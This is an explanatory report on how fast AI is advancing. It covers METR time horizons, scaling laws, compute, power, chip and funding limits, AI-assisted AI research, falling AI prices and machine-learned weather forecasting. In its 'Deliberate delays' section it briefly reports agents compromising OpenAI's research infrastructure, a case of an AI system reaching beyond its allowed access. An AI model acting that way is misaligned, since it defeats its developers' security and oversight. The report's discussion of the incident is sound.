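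A consistent error in the human times does not affect the doubling time. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out this way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the longest tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth is faster than the published figure.

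Even with perfect timings, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models made most of that easier gain between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so the trend overstates progress in those years.

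It does not explain the speed since then. METR estimated a time horizon of 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released 14 months later. That is an 18-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.4 months. Even at the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be just under five months.

METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels. A critic of the METR chart replies in Transformer, a publication about AI, that these comparisons share its flaws, since many also use guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. The objection is a fair reason not to treat the other trends as independent confirmation. If companies are training for the tests, part of the measured improvement may not carry over to other work.

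### Work that a computer cannot check

During training, developers can reward good outputs most easily when a computer can recognise them. A computer can test a program within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Models might therefore improve faster at tasks like programming than at tasks like choosing research directions.

METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

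Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he calculated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

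The gap is probably real, but those multiples exaggerate it. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch index, which are less direct than METR's own measurements of these models. The human times may also come from different kinds of workers. METR times people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as its maintainers did. If the companies counted the time that their own experienced staff would need, this difference could account for much, but not all, of the 33-fold gap.

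It is less clear whether models are also improving more slowly at messy work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, a computer could score even the messiest tasks, so the result may not extend to work whose quality people disagree about. Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, though this covers only four months at one company.

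### Why a time horizon is not a productivity figure

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. Productivity also depends on how much of a job consists of such tasks, what the model costs to run, and how long people spend checking its work. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success.

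Checking time matters most when a model often fails. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, or 20 hours of work, and gives them to a model with a two-hour horizon, which gets five right. If checking takes half an hour per task, the programmer spends 5 hours checking and 10 hours redoing the failures, for a total of 15 hours, a saving of a quarter. If checking takes an hour per task, the total is 20 hours and using the model saves no time.

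Suppose the horizon grows tenfold, to 20 hours, while the success curve keeps the shape it had in the earlier example. The model then succeeds at about 88% of two-hour tasks. With half an hour of checking per task, the programmer spends about 7.4 hours on work that took 15 hours with the weaker model, so the work goes only about twice as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent on checking, which a longer horizon doesn't shorten unless people come to trust the model enough to check less. The gain could be larger if the new model can also take on 20-hour tasks that the old one usually failed. METR says researchers would need much more detailed data on how people work, such as screen recordings, to convert horizons into time saved.

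## Can the improvement continue?

Machine learning will probably keep improving until about 2030, although computation can't keep growing at its present rate for that long. AI companies have been increasing the computation used for their leading models about fivefold every year, mostly by spending more, and costs are approaching hundreds of billions of dollars. AI systems that speed up AI research could make up for a slowdown in spending. They already help, but most of the evidence on how much is confidential.

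### What goes into a better model

A developer can improve a model by training it with more computation, letting it compute longer before it answers, finding more efficient algorithms, or gathering better data. All of these take research, which AI agents increasingly do as well as people.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these account for the whole trend, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. If training budgets stopped growing, computation would grow by only about 50% a year.

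Companies seldom publish how much computation they use to answer queries. As a rough guide, a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's chip capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less computation to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the yearly gain. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold gain, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. The estimates are close, but none covers the models of late 2026.

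Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, reported that the training text for leading models was growing 2.7-fold a year. The best recent numbers on research effort come from OpenAI, where the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 worth in October.

### What ten times the computation buys

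A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The model has N adjustable numbers, and its training text has D tokens, or word fragments. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. No model can get its error below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger model and more text can reduce the other two terms.

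For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens of text (D), the two removable terms are 0.084 and 0.163, which make up about 0.247 of a total error of 1.94. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much can raise both N and D by a factor of 3.16. The two terms then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, a sum of about 0.175. This removes 29% of the removable error but less than 4% of the total. A thousand times the computation would remove 64% of the removable error.

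These returns diminish steeply, but they don't imply that progress slows down. At fivefold growth a year, computation rises tenfold every 17 months, and each tenfold rise removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, "effective" computation grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold rise takes about ten months.

Small reductions in error can also matter a great deal in long tasks. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. With 29% fewer mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a 97-step task, which is about 40% longer.

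If mistakes fell in line with prediction error, 15-fold yearly growth in effective computation would lengthen the tasks models can complete by about 50% a year. That is far too little to explain METR's time horizons, which have been growing roughly tenfold a year. Either mistakes fall much faster than prediction error, or something besides the scaling law accounts for much of the growth.

The most likely addition is training that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct answers. OpenAI released the first models trained this way in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

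Part of that gain may be impossible to repeat. To use invented figures, if reward-based training's share of a model's computation rose from 1% to 50%, the computation used for it would have grown fifty times as much as the total. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the total. There is no sign of such a slowdown yet in METR's latest doubling time, which is 3.6 months.

### How a forecast for 2030 has fared

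*AI in 2030* extended existing trends and concluded that they could all continue to the end of the decade. The largest models of 2030 would then take about 10^29 operations to train, a thousand times as many as the largest models of 2025. Fourteen months after publication, most of its projections look right or too low.

| Quantity | In the September 2025 forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4–5× a year | 5× a year |
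| Computing power of AI chips | 2.3× a year (installed) | 2.5× a year (newly sold) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.49× a year |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2–3× a year | 3.5× a year |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3× a year | 4.7× in 2025 |
| FrontierMath benchmark | solved in 2027 at the earliest | 98% on the hardest tier in 2026 |

The revenue figure comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd also calculated an annualised rate of eightfold for early 2026. Almost everything else in the last column comes from Epoch AI, which is therefore largely assessing its own forecast. The definitions also differ slightly between the two columns.

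The size of the largest training run is the most important number and the hardest to check, because developers rarely disclose it. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the fivefold annual trend has held since then, the largest run should now be about ten times as big. Growth of just under threefold a year would be enough to reach 10^29 operations, 200 times Grok 4's total, by mid-2030, so the forecast for 2030 can come true even if the fivefold trend breaks.

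### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs already drew more than 100 megawatts and would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, an output only the largest power plants reach. It thought runs needing more than a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by then. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to start building by 2027 to have sites ready for 2029.

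Electricity grids are already delaying data centres. The International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's warning that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and developers will not build them all.

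Still, the agency's projection leaves a lot of electricity for AI. Three quarters of an extra 500 terawatt-hours a year averages about 43 gigawatts, more than four times what Epoch AI's largest run would need. The difficulty is getting enough of it to one place. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, or generate their own power from gas, or from solar panels with batteries.

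The delay from a power limit might also be shorter than it first appears. If the largest training run in 2030 could draw only 3 gigawatts, it would use 70% less computation than a 10-gigawatt run, other things being equal. If computation grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of nine months.

### Chips and memory

The supply of chips is a firmer limit on the fivefold yearly growth in training computation. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so a leading run's share of the world's AI chips must double every year for the trend to continue. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of them while it was under way. Doubling every year would bring that share to 20% in 2028 and to 80% in 2030, which is more than any company could buy.

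Longer training runs would postpone the problem, but Epoch AI expects runs to stay at a few months, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. Known construction plans also point to slower growth. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest data centre would grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

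I would therefore expect the fivefold trend to break by about 2028 or 2029.

The forecast for 2030 requires no more than about threefold growth a year, and at that rate a training run's share of the world's chips would rise only slowly.

Memory could also limit improvement, because a chip can't compute without data, and the International Energy Agency lists memory and chip packaging among the current shortages. The chips that companies do receive are getting better in this respect. Epoch AI's measure of capacity for running agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

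### Data, and tasks without an answer key

Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, and thought developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold. If the amount of data used in training kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the larger stock would last a little over two years longer.

More importantly, models can produce training data themselves. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful attempts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of human-written tokens led to trillions of generated ones for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Running out of human-written text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming.

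The method works less well where no computer can check the answer. Developers can ask another model to judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Nobody has a good estimate of when this will limit progress. Models already do worse at work that a computer can't check, but they are improving at it too, so the shortage of checkable tasks seems more likely to make progress uneven than to end it. That unevenness matters for productivity because so much office work can't be checked automatically.

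### Money

Epoch AI called investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast. The computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and companies will pay for it only if they expect AI to earn the money back.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and this spending has grown fourfold a year. If that continued, the annual rate would rise from $40 billion to $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028, about 2% of the US economy. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter. Four quarters at that rate would multiply it by 4.7, enough to keep up with the spending, but quarterly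 growth had just fallen from 144%.

OpenAI depends more on its investors. It had $10 billion in revenue in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

On these figures, a lack of money would start to slow progress around 2028, though not stop it, unless revenue keeps multiplying. Even if training budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still raise effective computation about 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold rise would take 18 months instead of 10. That calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which they may not if researchers need ever more computation to test their ideas.

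### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Higher spending would matter less if AI systems could find better algorithms by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures on how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

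Finishing more tasks also doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40% of staff implies that agents multiply output by about 1.67, since 60% of the staff with agents would produce as much as the full staff without them. If output grows less than proportionally with staff, the implied gain is smaller. Such surveys are weak evidence, though. METR (2026), reviewing a similar staff survey at Anthropic, objected to its small sample and cited earlier research on how badly people judge such effects.

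The best outside estimate concerns Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers:

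- Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the speed-up is 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

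Taken at face value, this means that each year AI adds about as much progress as would have taken 0.7 to 0.8 of a year without it. Anthropic's own estimate was close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, and that it gave a central estimate of just below double in the private version of the same report.

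Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw that evidence, and the scores come from benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated. A speed-up is likely, but its size is not well established.

### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

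Suppose researchers take a year to double the efficiency of their algorithms, which lets them run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, so progress accelerates without any new chips. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and progress slows down. The dispute is about whether ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

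*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. Amodei has argued that AI is increasingly building its successors, and in September he called for the industry to slow down.

The main objection is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. If a project takes four days of human work and six days of computation, agents that do the human part four times as fast shorten it from ten days to seven. Agents that do it instantly shorten it to six, a maximum speedup of 1.67 times. To do better, the agents would have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them, and they are weakest at that kind of judgement.

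OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) largely accepts this objection. The company expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computation to become a tighter constraint as other obstacles disappear. By August, its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but they did very little high-level planning, and over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Epoch AI's forecast also assumes that new algorithms depend on growing computation, although it notes that automated AI research could make progress faster than it projects.

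More data may not settle the question soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. The evidence so far fits a one-off gain in speed at least as well as it fits the start of a runaway process. A better test would be whether Anthropic's rate of progress doubles again while the amount of computation it uses grows no faster than before.

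### Deliberate delays

Companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and stopped reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. Computation for Astra in the affected experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

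In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the postponement does not bind its competitors.

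## Is AI getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did?

AI is getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did, when measured by the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI estimates that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, much faster than the prices of DNA sequencing, computing, batteries or electricity fell. The price of finished work has probably fallen more slowly. The effect of cheaper AI on productivity also depends on spending on AI, which is still a small share of the economy.

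### The price of light

Prices are hard to compare over time when the product keeps changing. Suppose a 10-cent candle gives 12 lumens of light for five hours, and a $2 bulb gives 800 lumens for 1,000 hours using $6 worth of electricity (invented prices). The bulb costs 20 times as much as the candle, but its light is about 170 times cheaper, at one cent per 1,000 lumen-hours instead of $1.67.

The economist William Nordhaus priced light in this way back to Babylonian times in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994). He chose lighting because illumination itself has not changed, even though its sources have. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. An error of less than 4% a year would produce that gap over two centuries. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce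 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series in working time instead of money, so it needs no correction for inflation.

A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance, such as 1,000 lumen-hours of light. Tracking the price of AI over time also requires one, because companies replace their models every few months.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's study *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) used benchmark scores as the fixed level of performance. It compared models, reasoning settings and token limits to find the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

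The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly the longer that level has been available. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, put the fall at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reach a level and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, not better technology.

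Their best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 scored 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price. This is far from typical, since a price falling 13-fold a year would drop only about 47-fold in 18 months.

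### What "54 times faster" means

Roodman and Bye conclude that AI's price is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These ratios most likely compare logarithmic rates, meaning how often each price halves. AI's price halves about every 3.2 months, and on this reading it would halve 54 times while the price of electricity halved once. Dividing the yearly multiples would make no sense, because AI's price falls about 13-fold a year and 13 divided by 54 is less than one, which would mean that electricity had become more expensive.

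The last two columns here follow from the published ratios and are approximate:

| Technology | AI's price falls faster by | Implied fall per year | Implied time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed score | – | 92% | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 times | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | 54 times | 5% | 15 years |

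The figure for electricity is an average over a century, much of it after the technology had matured, while the figure for AI covers a few years near the start of its commercial life. Comparing the fastest few years of each technology would be fairer and might narrow the gap.

The products also differ. A benchmark score is a result that users get from AI, whereas electricity is an input that people turn into light or motion using bulbs and motors, which also improved. Nordhaus's method would count those improvements, so it would show electricity's price falling faster. But even adding 4% a year, roughly the size of his correction for light, would leave the decline below 10% a year, still far slower than AI's.

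### Why other estimates are lower

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first released in November 2025, estimated a fall of five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to the models that offered the best performance for their price:

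log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time in years

The price of the same performance on GPQA Diamond fell about 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. It fell 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics benchmark and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. Software engineering is the closest of these tasks to paid work, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so its price may not have fallen at all.

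Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why prices fell. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. They therefore attributed the difference between the price trend for open-weight models and the overall trend to shrinking margins on other models. On GPQA Diamond, they attributed a 3.2-fold fall to better algorithms, 1.4-fold to cheaper hardware and 1.15-fold to shrinking margins, for a combined fall of about 5.3-fold. On the mathematics benchmark, the same method attributes a 2.5-fold fall to margins, so falling prices can greatly overstate technical progress.

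These results don't clearly contradict Epoch AI's, because the periods differ and the uncertainty is large. Even a fivefold fall each year would be about 2.5 times as fast as the implied rate for DNA sequencing.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline by measuring prices across the whole market instead of the cheapest way to reach a given score. Existing models' list prices fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies mostly improve what they offer by releasing new models at similar prices. After adjusting for the new models' greater capability, Zhu estimated that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and none came from January to July 2026.

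A fall of 40% a year is slower than the implied rate for DNA sequencing and only slightly faster than that for computing, so whether AI's price has fallen fastest depends on the buyer. Someone who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month may save as much as Epoch AI found, but prices across the market have fallen much less.

Zhu's main figure is a price per token, though, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task. His data on completed tasks are consistent with either a rise or a fall in price. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's analysis, so they can't be used to test its estimate.

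His paper reports signs that newer models had been trained on questions from six of the benchmarks behind his capability scale, a problem that could affect every study of this kind. A small model that has memorised the answers would make a high score look very cheap. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one method it cut the estimated price fall from 59% a year to 32%.

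### From benchmark answers to finished work

Outside benchmarks, people often have to check AI's work before they can use it. Suppose a model drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer spends $50 worth of time checking it. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total cost falls by less than 2%, from $51 to about $50.08. The customer's total cost can fall 13-fold only if the lawyer also spends less time checking.

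Investors may also be subsidizing prices. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly larger than its revenue, so it would have had to roughly double its prices to break even on the same sales. Even if the whole industry had gone from no subsidy to one of that size in three years, the underlying cost would still have fallen about tenfold a year instead of 13-fold.

Many users keep moving to better models instead of paying less for the same performance. The smartest models are often not cheap, although Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes AI models as "Smarter and cheaper". Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs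 ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

### Why a price fall is not a productivity gain

A simple rule links prices to growth:

contribution to growth ≈ share of spending × rate of price decline

It is a version of Hulten's theorem that uses the fall in the product's price as a proxy for the productivity gain of the industry that makes it.

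Suppose an insurer has costs of $100 million a year, including $1 million for AI. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, or about 92%, the same service costs $77,000 and the firm saves about 0.9% of its costs. If the price falls 13-fold again the next year, the firm saves only another $71,000, or 0.07%. Further price falls save the firm even less unless it finds new uses for AI.

The firm could instead keep spending $1 million and use 13 times as much AI each year. For such a large change, the rule requires the logarithmic rate, which is about 2.6 for a 13-fold fall in price. The contribution is then 1% × 2.6, or 2.6% a year, but only if the firm can put all the extra AI to good use.

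The same calculation gives a rough figure for the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. This equals about 0.36% of a $30 trillion economy. It is a crude measure of American spending on AI, because it includes foreign customers and leaves out other sellers. The possible contributions, in percentage points a year, are:

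| Rate of price decline | Same amount of AI | Same spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 13-fold a year | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Zhu, 40% a year | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The highest figure is more than twice steam's peak contribution but well below the 1.5 points that information technology added between 1995 and 2004. If spending stays constant, AI would need a share of about 0.6% of the economy to match information technology at Epoch AI's rate, and nearly 3% at Zhu's rate.

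Several assumptions could make these figures too high. The 13-fold rate applies to a fixed level of performance, but customers spend much of their money on the newest models. When a price falls because sellers accept smaller margins or investors subsidize it, buyers gain what the sellers or investors lose, and the country produces no more than before. The figures for constant spending also assume that firms can use 13 times as much AI each year, which is unlikely if people have to check the results.

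Other assumptions make the figures too low. Spending on AI is growing quickly, so today's share understates its share in later years. The share also leaves out the benefits to people who use chatbots for free, although GDP mostly misses those too. A quality-adjusted price can be tracked only after some model has reached a given level of performance, so the calculation omits the value of doing things that were previously impossible. It also leaves out gains from reorganising work around AI or from faster research.

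Cheaper computing did not guarantee those wider gains in the past. Coyle and Hampton (2023) concluded that if technology helps to explain the slowdown in productivity growth, the cause is more likely to lie in skills and organisation than in computing power.

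## Does machine learning outperform the methods scientists already use?

In weather forecasting, machine learning usually beats the older method and costs far less to run. In mathematics, AI has proved results that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Most papers reporting that machine learning solves fluid equations faster than older methods made unfair comparisons, and as of October 2026 no drug discovered by AI had full approval in the United States.

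### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid. A supercomputer takes the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at each point, uses the equations of physics to calculate their values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. A ten-day run of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, took about an hour. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out that such models improve when experts refine the methods or use faster computers, but that a longer record of past weather does not directly improve them.

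GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained its 36.7 million adjustable numbers on 39 years of past weather and did not give it the equations of physics. The model represents the state of the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points. It takes the state now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It then treats that prediction as the current state and predicts the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps and less than a minute on one chip.

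However, GraphCast learned partly from the output of the older method. Its training data came from ERA5, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### The head-to-head scores

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 90% of them, and most of its losses were in the stratosphere, above nearly all weather.

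GraphCast might have scored better because its forecasts were smoother. Its training penalised large misses heavily, so when a storm's position is uncertain, it predicts a smooth average of the possibilities. Such a forecast can score well without being more useful. To test this explanation, the researchers blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each its best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the combinations.

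Weather services also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the chance of a storm is about 20%. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI model that produces ensembles. The model starts each step with random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so different noise produces a different forecast. On a score that rewards accurate probabilities, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 97.4% of 1,320 comparisons. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

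ECMWF's own model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report a gain of 12 to 24 hours over the physics-based system, so a five-day AIFS forecast is about as accurate as a physics-based forecast for four to four and a half days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5–15% lower for most variables. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength and forecasts heavy rain too rarely.

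The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found the same split between forecasts of cyclones' paths and forecasts of their strength. One forecast from its AI model needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent, according to NOAA (2025), but TechSpot reports that the agency's energy figures leave out training. That is a serious omission, because training probably accounts for most of the computing such a model uses. Training GraphCast, for example, took 32 chips about four weeks, as much chip time as 1.3 million ten-day forecasts. A service that ran it four times a day would need almost 900 years to use that much on forecasting. The true reduction in computing is therefore smaller than the published ratios.

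### Record-breaking weather

A learned model might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this with heat, cold and wind that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. The test included nearly 163,000 heat records from 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately. The physics-based model HRES was more accurate than GraphCast and two other AI models at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew steadily as records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have trouble extrapolating.

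But all three models give a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes, and an average rarely breaks records. Suppose 36°C and 42°C are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 40°C. The average is 39°C, so a model that predicts averages will not forecast a record, even if it calculates the average perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model produces one of the possible outcomes, so it will forecast a record about half the time.

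Averaging does not explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. On the days that reach 42°C, the average is wrong by 3 degrees. The single run is exactly right half the time and wrong by 6 degrees the other half, so its typical error (the root mean square) is larger, at 4.2 degrees. Yet HRES had smaller errors on records, so it must have had better information about those days or benefited from the data used to score it.

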